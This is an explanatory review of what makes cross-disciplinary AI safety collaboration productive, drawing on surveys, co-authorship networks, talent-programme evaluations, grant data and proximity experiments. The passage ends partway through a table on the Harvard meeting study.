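# What makes cross-disciplinary collaboration on AI safety productive

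## Who works together on AI safety, and how success is measured

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of the technical work relies on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Some safety questions also need a domain expert, a specialist in a field other than machine learning whose knowledge is relevant to the question, such as a virologist or a psychologist. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on non-technical work.

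Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They also observe that many researchers who would accept this definition act on a narrower one, which covers catastrophes from future systems and leaves work on bias or privacy at the margin. The definition matters because the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members read and whom they work with. A sociologist who studies biased hiring software, for example, is a colleague only under the broad definition. Researchers also disagree about what alignment means. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Two people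 can therefore agree to collaborate on alignment while having different problems in mind.

### Why machine learning is not enough

To learn whether a chatbot helps a novice do dangerous biology, developers can give the model a written exam. The best models now outscore experts on several of these exams, but the exams don't test manual skill or whether a beginner would know what to ask. Testing those requires watching beginners work in a laboratory, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did with 153 of them in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Such a study needs people who know how to run a laboratory and a controlled trial. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, lists these "uplift studies" among its priorities. It also calls for real-world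 trials of how AI affects mental health, rolled out cautiously in stages like a clinical trial.

A different problem arises when an AI system knows more than the people supervising it. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and those judgements become less useful once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who could not have assessed either answer without help decides which side won. Whether debate works depends on how people weigh arguments, which is why the case for bringing social scientists into AI safety, first made in 2019, started from this question.

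In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of the same model argued for three turns each. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

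The experiment drew on research into prior beliefs and the wisdom of crowds, and its authors came from neuroscience laboratories as well as computing departments. Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from language models in place of human judges, and in most settings debate brought the models no comparable gain. Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 and fell for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. A team that had used only models as judges, which is far quicker than recruiting people, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how debate affects human judges.

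### Working side by side and combining methods

Having several disciplines on a project says little about how closely they work. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review of research on scientific teamwork in the United States and elsewhere, separates two cases. In multidisciplinary research, specialists work in parallel or one after another towards a shared goal. They meet now and then to exchange results, and each keeps the methods and theories of the home discipline. Interdisciplinary research blends those methods and theories to answer a question that exceeds any one discipline. ("Cross-disciplinary" covers both.)

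For the biology question, a multidisciplinary team might have a virologist write exam questions and an engineer run the model on them, with little discussion between the two. An interdisciplinary team would design one trial together, in which the virologist defines a successful experiment, the statistician tests for that outcome, and the engineer uses knowledge of the model to decide what help participants receive. The joint trial answers a harder question but requires much more discussion, and it is not always the better choice. Parallel work lets each specialty analyse its own part of a problem, which NC State University's *The difference between multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and convergence research* calls often necessary for complex questions. A team that needs only a set of exam questions gains little from months of joint design.

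### Four ways to organise a collaboration

Four arrangements recur in AI safety:

- A **fellowship** is a funded programme of fixed length in which a researcher carries out a project, usually with a mentor. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort; some 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round.
- A **residency** is a period in which participants work in the same place.
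- A **remote team** has members in different places who work together through calls, messages and shared documents.
- A **specialist's post inside a laboratory** is a job for a domain expert, without the fixed end date of a fellowship, at an organisation that builds or studies AI systems.

These categories overlap because "fellowship" refers to funding and duration, while "residency" refers to where people work. A fellowship can therefore be a residency or run entirely online. If a residential fellowship produces more than a remote one, the shared office may be a reason, but the residential programme may also pay better or attract stronger applicants. Posts inside companies are especially hard to assess from outside because, as the National Academies note, companies rarely share data on what their teamwork practices achieve.

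### What "productive" can mean

The simplest standard is whether a team achieved its own goals, which is how a National Academies committee defined effectiveness in 2015. This is fair for judging a single team but poor for comparing teams, since an unambitious team can meet its goals easily and many teams revise their goals along the way. Evaluators therefore use things they can count or ask about.

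One measure of success is the number of papers finished, which publication databases and the programmes themselves record. A count of papers leaves out software and datasets, which the National Academies recommend tracking separately, and work that companies keep internal. It also depends heavily on when the count is made, so comparing an old programme with a new one partly compares their ages. In a survey that MATS sent to its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 75% of respondents from cohort 7.1 reported a publication since the programme, compared with 40% and 33% from the next two cohorts. The later fellows may have been less productive, but they had also had less time to publish. The percentages are rough because each cohort had only 15 to 20 respondents.

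**Citations.** Databases record citations too, and a high count is some evidence that other researchers found a work useful. But one or two famous papers can inflate a team's total. Some evaluators use the journal's impact factor instead, but that is an average over everything the journal printed, so it is weak evidence about any single article.

**New ideas.** Nobody records new ideas directly, so researchers infer them from citation patterns. The disruption index, for instance, measures whether later papers cite a work without citing the works it built on. Expert panels can also judge novelty by reading the work, but this costs more, and a cross-disciplinary project needs panelists from each of its disciplines. Patents are a third proxy, but the National Academies caution that teams in a young field may produce more inventions, whatever their quality, because there is more left to invent.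 This caution applies to AI safety in particular.

**Use by others in the field.** A test that several AI developers run before releasing a model may matter more than a well-cited paper. No single body tracks such use. Developers, government agencies and nonprofits each see only part of it, and a company may adopt a method without announcing it. The effects can also take years to appear, and the researchers who did the work seldom have time to follow up.

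**Lasting collaborations.** Co-authorship records show who has published together again, but not whether an engineer now calls a biologist before designing a test. The National Academies single out such professional ties as something co-author networks cannot capture. Researchers can instead survey members about whether they want to keep working together, which is called team viability. A team can perform well even if its members don't want to work together again. Viability has no agreed scale, so results from different surveys are hard to compare.

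AI safety programmes rely on career changes that would not have happened otherwise more than on most other outcomes, but the evidence for these changes is weak. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or give the number of graduates behind the figure.

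Even an accurate placement rate would not show whether the person would have entered the field anyway, or whether the employer would have hired somebody equally good. If either is true, as Thomas-Walters points out, the programme has changed where someone works without enlarging the field. Participants can offer an opinion on the first question, but only employers can comment on the second. There is reason for doubt on both. Some 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests a group already determined to do this work. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni said the programme had helped them with research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skill adds to what the field can do, but a better résumé may mainly decide which of two capable applicants gets the job, although it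 also saves the employer some searching.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the fellowship exists mainly to speed talented people into AI safety careers, so hires that would have happened eventually still count. He cited an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, though those two words cover a wide range of confidence. The same survey includes more persuasive evidence from Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who said it would not exist without MATS. He is well placed to know how Apollo began, but one case doesn't show how much MATS helps the typical fellow.

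Thomas-Walters proposes improving evaluation cheaply by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Most programmes already hold the scores and contact details, and public profiles show where people went to work. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. A commenter who had worked with the training programme ML4Good objected that such courses exist largely for their few best participants, whom the comparison would leave out. Replying to a different commenter with a similar worry, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Both points seem right. A funder could use the comparison to judge whether ten more places are worth paying for, but not whether the programme should exist.

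### One workshop, two verdicts

Whether a project is judged a success can depend on the measure used. In April 2016 the ethicist Wendell Wallach and three co-chairs brought computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and governance specialists to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to discuss AI and human values. Wallach had not planned for concrete proposals, and Davey (2016), in *Silo Busting in AI Research*, reports no paper from the meeting, so an evaluator who counted publications would have judged it a failure.

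Judged by the number of collaborations it started, the workshop would have looked successful. Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant introduced a pilot project on the international governance of AI, and nearly everyone present agreed to work on it. By December the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the engineering association IEEE had agreed to become active partners. Still, an institution can agree to a partnership without committing much, and eight months is too short a time to call one lasting. Wallach thought that the most valuable results "would be hard to quantify". He may well be right, but his view is weak evidence of success because the organiser of an unproductive workshop would think the same.

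### Evidence from other fields

Most of the strong evidence on what makes collaboration work comes from science in general, where researchers can compare large numbers of papers and teams over many years. Some comes from outside science. The 2015 National Academies committee based its conclusions about team composition, training and leadership largely on studies of non-scientific teams, and recommended that researchers adapt and test them on scientific teams. A finding applied to an AI safety fellowship may therefore have been generalized twice, first from other teams to scientific teams and then to AI safety.

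This evidence comes from other sciences and may not fully apply to AI safety, which is a young and small field. Most of the programmes in the 2026 audit last less than six months, which leaves little time for specialists to learn each other's methods or for citations to accumulate. Findings about how people misunderstand each other across disciplines probably carry over well, since that difficulty arises in any field. Findings that depend on university promotion rules or decades of citation data need more caution, because a fellow on a short contract may never come up for tenure and may publish the main result as a blog post.

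## How often disciplines collaborate, and what stops them

Two recent studies measured how much AI safety researchers work across disciplines, one by asking them and the other by tracing who publishes with whom. In both, researchers mostly stayed within their own group. Neither study counted collaborations with natural scientists such as virologists, so they don't show how common those are.

### What researchers report

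Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, and interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical work such as training and testing models, and 26 were "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI's effects on people with the methods of psychology and social science. Another 25 worked on governance, which included law and economics, and 10 did normative work such as ethical theory.

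Respondents rated how much they collaborated with each of these four areas, on a scale from "never" to "always". Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. The normative group was too small to test. These ratings can be used to rank groups, but they don't show what share of projects cross disciplines, because respondents may differ in what they mean by "often" or "sometimes". The list of areas also left out biology and medicine, so a technical researcher who worked with a virologist every day could still have scored low on collaboration.

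Most of the survey concerned research with human subjects, which is any study that collects data directly from people, from interviews to controlled experiments. This is a good test case because such studies are where technical researchers most clearly need methods from other disciplines. The results may not apply to every collaboration, since a team that wants a virologist's advice on an exam question faces fewer hurdles.

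To find out how much each group values such research, Bo and colleagues described four possible harms. Two are already visible: programmers losing their skills by relying on AI, and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. The other two, the loss of minority languages and human extinction, lie further off. Respondents considered biased decisions and extinction the more serious risks. For each harm they rated the usefulness of several methods, only some of which involved people. In the case of lost skills, one option was to test employees' programming over time, and another was to run a benchmark, an automated test of the model's answers. A statistical model of the gap between the two kinds of rating gave this estimate, in points on a five-point scale:

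preference for human methods = 0.74 − 0.38 (if the risk is low) − 0.33 (if the harm lies in the future) − 0.32 (if the respondent is a technical researcher)

The starting value of 0.74 is a sociotechnical researcher's preference for methods that involve people when considering a serious, current harm. For the same harm, technical researchers favoured these methods by 0.42 points. Their preference shrank to 0.09 for extinction, and for the loss of languages they leaned towards methods without people (−0.29). The figures for technical researchers are sums that assume they differ from sociotechnical researchers by the same amount on every harm. Governance researchers scored 0.24 points below the sociotechnical group, a difference that could be due to chance.

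Technical researchers therefore value human studies less than their colleagues do, but they don't reject them. The drop for extinction is understandable because researchers can't study people who have lived through a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Respondents in every group also said they would like to do more human research than they do now, so preference can't fully explain why there is so little of it.

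The sample limits what we can conclude from these answers. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, and only seven respondents worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered, and most already had some experience of human research or something close to it. Everyone on the research team had also done such studies. Bo and colleagues argue that the real differences between groups are probably larger, because committed sceptics stayed away. That seems likely for attitudes, but the real differences in collaboration could be smaller, because sociotechnical researchers who never work with engineers also had little reason to attend the conference.

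### Who publishes with whom

Publication records avoid the problem of self-report. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and security. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as safety papers and those that matched only ethics terms as ethics papers. Only 9.5% matched both. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers together.

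Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors with the same label. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. Tests on randomised versions of the network ruled out chance.

Dividing researchers into two separate camps is still too simple, because 51% of the authors in the network had the mixed label. But a safety researcher gets that label if their papers match even one ethics term, such as "misinformation". The keywords were also imprecise. In a check on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41%, and 80% of ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keyword counts.

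Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Well-connected authors link everybody in this network to everybody else, and the divide between safety and ethics adds very little to the network's dependence on them.

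The share of author pairs that a short chain can connect is better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the share was even lower among pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%), while it was 23.6% among pairs of safety researchers. Some of the distance between the fields therefore reflects how poorly connected ethics researchers are to one another.

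The map leaves out journals, preprints and advice that never led to a shared paper, so it understates contact between disciplines by an unknown amount. Still, two quite different methods both suggest that technical safety researchers work mostly with each other, which makes the tendency credible even though its exact size is uncertain.

Some of the separation is deliberate. Roytburg and Miller describe the ethics side's complaint that speculation about future catastrophes draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a system. The two sides also mean different things by "alignment". More introductions between them would help people who lack contacts, but would not settle the disagreement about which work is worth doing.

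### Time, money and missing skills

Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues also rated how much various obstacles had limited their own research with human subjects, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
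| Uncertainty about how to run such studies | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing datasets | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference to leave such studies to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about fit with the research question | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty with ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concerns about publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concerns about career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

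Time and money came first among the obstacles. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had planned an estimated $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but dropped it after losing a major grant. These are only two people's figures, but the difference is large enough to influence what a junior researcher attempts. An interviewee also described a colleague who ran large human studies and longed to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work reliably produces a result.

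A shortage of collaborators mattered less on average, though normative researchers rated it 2.1. Another obstacle is that many organisations outside universities lack a committee that can approve research on people. A policy manager at one nonprofit got around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which have such committees.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers both gave doubts about the usefulness of human studies a low rating as an obstacle, 1.1. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to run one at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. Among those who answered, then, lack of know-how held technical researchers back more than doubts about usefulness did. This is encouraging, because a collaborator can supply know-how. However, the question was optional, and researchers who consider human studies worthless and have never tried to run one may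 well have skipped it.

### Sound doubts and unfamiliarity

Technical researchers have good reasons to hesitate before starting a human study. Developers replace their models so often that a trial can describe an outdated system by the time the trial is published. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in 2026, tested models from mid-2025. Rerunning a benchmark on each new model takes far less effort than repeating a trial. One interviewee suggested that, for studying effects on whole populations, simulation may be more practical than recruiting people.

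Many existing human studies are also poor. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that randomised trials of how people work with AI were badly designed and lacked proper controls. A sociotechnical researcher said some studies used methods that could not answer the research question, and a philosopher doubted the way experiments measure "trust" in AI. None of these three belonged to the technical group, so their criticism is unlikely to come from prejudice against human research.

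Objections of this kind are specific, and a psychologist or statistician can often answer them with a better design. The problem of speed is harder to fix. Simulating people is faster than studying real ones, but it introduces errors of its own, as it did in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues. Teams that rely on simulation need to check it against real people at least occasionally.

Other objections came from unfamiliarity. One technical interviewee thought that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Interviewers can mislead by choosing which passages to report, but engineers can do the same with benchmark results. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale dismiss any study of ten people. Whether ten are enough depends on the question. Ten careful interviews could reveal how someone comes to depend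 on a chatbot, but not how common this is.

Prestige also discouraged collaboration, for reasons unrelated to evidence. A student in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to attribute her interest in them to her being a woman. A doctoral student whose adviser was devoted to benchmarks planned to slip the social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Better study design would not have helped either student, but a second supervisor from another field might have. Suspicion also runs the other way. One technical interviewee thought that AI safety researchers are probably prejudiced against traditional academia, which has much of the expertise in human research.

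Bo and colleagues warn against what they call "human-washing", a quick fix in which researchers add human participants to a project to make it look rigorous. If conferences required human studies before authors knew how to run them, more weak trials would follow, and technical researchers would have better reason to distrust human studies.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Career worries had the lowest average rating, 0.93, but that average excludes anyone who had already left the field because of them. Research on science in general has a longer record of what happens to people who combine disciplines.

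Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, an early version of a study published in 2017, examined 854 scientists at 52 American research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the fields of the work that it cites:

score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, which is 1 for a field compared with itself. The sum runs over every combination of fields. An article scores much higher for combining dissimilar fields than for combining similar ones. If it divides its references equally between two fields with a similarity of 0.8, as two branches of engineering might have, it scores 0.10. If the similarity is only 0.1, it scores 0.45.

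In the final version of *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018), an increase of 0.10 in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score went with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations. The early version had slightly different estimates. In that version, a scientist more interdisciplinary than 80% of the sample would publish 24 papers, against 26 for one at the 20% mark, and receive 297 citations instead of 253. This comparison leaves out the citations that a scientist loses by publishing less. With those included, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more uneven records, with more successes and more papers that few people cited.

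The loss of output occurred when scientists blended distant fields within the same article. Those who worked in several disciplines but kept each paper within one of them published no less than others. The number of fields scientists cited, ignoring how far apart they were, was correlated with publishing more papers. In the National Academies' terms, the penalty applies to interdisciplinary work, not multidisciplinary work. It would probably have little effect on a safety team that needs only separate contributions from a virologist and an engineer.

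Leahey and colleagues found little support for many scientists' view that peer review is to blame. Among 711 articles in two journals, the interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. This is weak evidence because the two journals had similar average interdisciplinarity scores (0.64 and 0.59) and the sample excluded rejected papers. Among 220 working papers by the same scientists, those that eventually reached a journal were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that had not.

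The delay seems to arise earlier, while people are still doing the work. In a survey of 68 of the scientists about their latest joint paper, those with more interdisciplinary papers said communication was less clear and more difficult, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The penalty was also smaller for scientists who kept working with the same collaborators. The first project between two disciplines is therefore likely to be the slowest, and a programme that judges a partnership by that project alone may give up on it too early.

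Even scholars with secure jobs find interdisciplinary work demanding. Leahey and a colleague interviewed 18 tenured humanities scholars who had won year-long fellowships to train in a second discipline. 78% said that their interdisciplinary work took more time, and 89% mentioned the extra mental effort. One historian first had to learn how to learn in the new field. AI safety fellows usually have much less than a year and seldom have a permanent post to return to.

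### Who stays in research

Counting the papers of established scientists misses people who stopped publishing early. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) tracked 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They scored each person's work from around the time of the doctorate by the share of references outside a paper's main discipline, and they treated five years without a publication as the end of a publishing career. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by year eight. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The most specialised quarter also stopped earlier than this middle group.

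Most of the departures came in the years when researchers compete for faculty posts and approach tenure. Berkes and colleagues suspect that departments reward work within their own discipline, but their data can't rule out that people with broad skills leave because they find good jobs elsewhere. A biologist who leaves a university to test models at an AI company may never publish again, and the figures would then count them as a lost researcher even though they had moved into AI safety.

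In the biomedical data, interdisciplinary papers were less likely to end up in the bottom quarter for citations (11 or fewer), whereas Leahey's earlier study reported more failures as well as more successes. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Leahey measured the spread of each scientist's citations, and a few very successful papers can widen that spread without any extra failures. Much of the advantage in the biomedical data also came from the poor performance of papers that cited nothing outside their own discipline, which papers with even a little breadth avoided.

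A third comparison is harder to reconcile with the others. *The advantages of interdisciplinarity in modern science* (2017) found that moderately broad scientists performed worse than specialists, but very broad ones performed better at every stage of their careers. In the biomedical data, the broadest researchers were the first to leave. Survivorship bias may explain part of the contrast. If very broad researchers who struggle give up early, those who remain will look exceptionally successful, and their record may not predict how a young researcher would do by combining two fields.

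Researchers who began as specialists and broadened later drove most of the growth in interdisciplinary biomedical research. Established specialists have a reputation and often a secure post before they work outside their field, so a safety project is probably less risky for their careers than for a new graduate's. Those who broadened later gained slightly less from interdisciplinary papers than researchers who had been broad from the start.

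In *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, Fini reports that interdisciplinary scientists face a heavier penalty from their peers the better they perform, and attributes this to the threat they pose to the status quo. But it is hard to tell whether peers feel threatened or honestly disagree about what excellent work in two fields looks like.

### Winning grants

To learn whether funders turn down interdisciplinary projects more often, one needs the rejected proposals, which funders seldom release. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, obtained data on all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants to this scheme choose from 1,238 research fields and give each a percentage. Bromham and colleagues converted the percentages into a score from 0,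 for a single field, to 1, for an even balance of very distant fields. They borrowed the measure from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species in an area. The line that best fitted the results was:

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

This gives proposals with a score of 0 a 20.5% chance of funding and those with a score of 1 a 14.7% chance. A gap of about six percentage points is serious when four in five proposals fail, but most applicants would face a smaller gap because these scores are the two extremes. The pattern appeared in nearly every research field and remained after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the applicants' institutions.

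Proposals with more investigators were slightly more likely to succeed. The number of investigators was almost unrelated to how interdisciplinary a proposal was, since one person can plan a project that spans several fields. The lower success rate was therefore associated with the mixture of subjects rather than the size of the team. The same caution applies to all the studies that score references, because they measure what a researcher draws on rather than whom the researcher works with.

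Bromham and colleagues do not identify the cause. Reviewers may understand only their own part of a mixed proposal and mark down the rest, in which case reviewers with experience in several fields would help. Or some mixed proposals may be less focused, particularly if the partners had little time to develop a common plan. If so, a small planning grant would help more.

Although interdisciplinary proposals have a lower success rate, Berkes and colleagues cite later work in which interdisciplinary researchers eventually won more grants, and more money, than their specialised peers. Both findings can be true if interdisciplinary researchers apply more often, or if those who persist learn to write better applications.

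The evidence on grants for AI safety is thin. Bo and colleagues argue that funding calls such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project concentrate on technical topics, which discourages researchers who study people from applying. One of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen funders begin to include sociotechnical work. Neither observation shows how often a cross-disciplinary proposal succeeds. A funder could find out by scoring its past applications, including the rejected ones, as Bromham and colleagues did with Australian grant applications.

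## How collaborators find each other

Grant panels and promotion rules affect people who already want to work together, but many possible collaborations never start because the two people who would benefit don't meet. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, a shortage of collaborators ranked below lack of time and money. That may understate the problem, since researchers can't report lacking a particular collaborator if they don't know that person exists.

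### From meeting to joint project

In *What Makes Collaborations across a Distance Succeed*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada repeat an account from earlier research of how working near each other leads people to collaborate. People who work near each other meet often, some of those meetings turn into conversations about work, and some of those conversations lead to a project.

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) describes how a conference led to a collaboration between scientists who did not share a workplace. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear a talk by Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny about their work on chromosomes. He became convinced that his laboratory's experimental methods could improve their computational models, and he approached them afterwards. Their three laboratories went on to collaborate and published a paper in *Science* in 2018.

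People commit to a joint project last because it can take years, and they want to know a good deal about a partner first. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues list complementary skills, current interests, access to money and equipment, free time and whether the two people get on. Little of this appears on a staff web page. Economists call the effort of finding it out a search cost, and conversation is one of the easiest ways to reduce it.

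People from different fields rarely meet. Universities usually assign offices and laboratories by department, so people from the same discipline work near each other. Two chemists in different buildings may still read the same journals and hear each other's talks, but a virologist and a machine learning engineer probably do neither. In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship map, most links joined authors with the same label. This could be because few people meet across fields, or because they meet but prefer to work with people from their own field.

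A shared conference can partly make up for researchers working in separate buildings. Cognitive science, which draws on psychology, computing, linguistics and other disciplines, has held one every year since 1979. Schunn and colleagues surveyed researchers who had joint papers at the 1995 meeting and classified 15 of 55 collaborations as long-distance. The long-distance collaborations were more often recent than the local ones, which suggests that most began at a distance rather than in a shared department. The survey doesn't show where the partners first met.

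### Testing whether meetings matter

Researchers choose where they work and whom they talk to, so simply comparing those who work near each other with those who don't would exaggerate the effect of proximity on collaboration. A fair test needs someone other than the researchers to decide who meets whom.

Boudreau and colleagues arranged this at Harvard Medical School by redesigning a competition for $50,000 grants to apply advanced medical imaging to clinical problems. Applicants had to attend one of three evening meetings in early 2012. The organisers divided each evening's participants at random among four rooms. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards all 402 participants received a booklet with everybody's poster and contact details. The only difference between people who had shared a room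 and those who hadn't was therefore the chance to talk there.

Of the 19,962 pairs of people who came on the same evening but were in different rooms, 33 (0.16%) put their names on the same application a few weeks later. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) did. The rate was 75% higher for pairs who shared a room, but both rates were very low because almost all pairs of people in a large group never work together. About 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so sharing rooms over the three evenings produced roughly eight extra pairs.

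The estimate is imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a range from 4% to 112%, and their basic comparison was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as other applications. The experiment is fairly good evidence that meetings create collaborations, but it provides no evidence that those collaborations are better.

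Having published together raised a pair's chance of applying together by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of the room. Two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended the meetings, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere.

The economist Robert Solow credited an office near Paul Samuelson's with drawing him away from a career in statistics. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) opens with this story and studies long-term neighbours at the Jussieu university campus in Paris, where asbestos removal began in the late 1990s and took 17 years. A separate agency moved laboratories around the campus, often at short notice and with little regard for researchers' wishes. As a result, 383 pairs of laboratories shared a building for the first time, and 248 pairs that had shared a building no longer did.

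Catalini compared each pair's joint publications before and after the move, and accounted for general trends by using pairs whose distance had not changed. In a given year, 0.4% of all pairs published together. Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of publishing together that year by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as an increase of 3.5 times. The rise began two or more years after the move.

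The new locations weren't assigned at random, and an influential laboratory might have lobbied for a place next to a favoured partner. If many had done so, joint work would probably have started to rise before the moves, and it didn't. This makes the Paris result credible, though less secure than it would be if the locations had been random.

In the Paris study, separating laboratories had no clear effect on whether they published together. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun uses the study to argue that proximity matters when researchers start working together and much less afterward. The study's estimates fit that view, but they are too noisy to rule out a substantial drop in joint publications.

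New neighbours also replaced other partners. Catalini counted only the campus affiliations listed on each laboratory's papers. While a laboratory was away from its original building, the share of these affiliations belonging to other laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the share belonging to laboratories in other campus buildings fell by 3.7 points. These figures come from a weaker comparison than the one between pairs, but they are a reason to count the collaborations that a new seating plan displaces as well as those it creates.

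### How much partners need in common

The Harvard organisers wanted imaging specialists to meet clinicians, because progress in the field needs both. Sharing a room helped these mixed pairs no more than it helped other pairs. Of the pairs that applied together, mixed pairs made up 9 of the 19 that had shared a room and 16 of the 33 that had been in different rooms.

Clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, did matter. Of the pairs that applied together, 11 of the 19 from the same room worked in the same area, compared with 9 of the 33 from different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues could not detect any effect of sharing a room for people in different areas.

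The two findings may fit together. An imaging specialist and a neurologist who both study stroke have different skills but the same problem, so they can move quickly from an introduction to a plan. An imaging specialist who studies stroke and a clinician who treats skin cancer would first have to find a problem to work on together. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not examine that combination separately, and 19 pairs are too few to split into many subgroups. An earlier version, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also reported larger effects for former co-authors and for pairs that included a woman. In the final paper, neither difference was statistically clear, but the result for clinical area held up in several analyses.

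Lane and colleagues followed the same scientists' publications from 2013 to 2018 to see what the meetings led to. Electronic badges had also recorded when two people stood face to face. The badges worked for 306 participants, who formed 15,817 pairs. Of these pairs, 27% had shared a room, but only 7.8% talked for at least a minute.

Across all pairs, sharing a room made no measurable difference to the number of joint papers. Lane and colleagues then divided the pairs by clinical area. People choose whom to talk to, so they used the random room assignments to estimate what talking itself had done:

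| Overlap in clinical area | Share of pairs | Estimated effect of talking on joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | No meaningful change |
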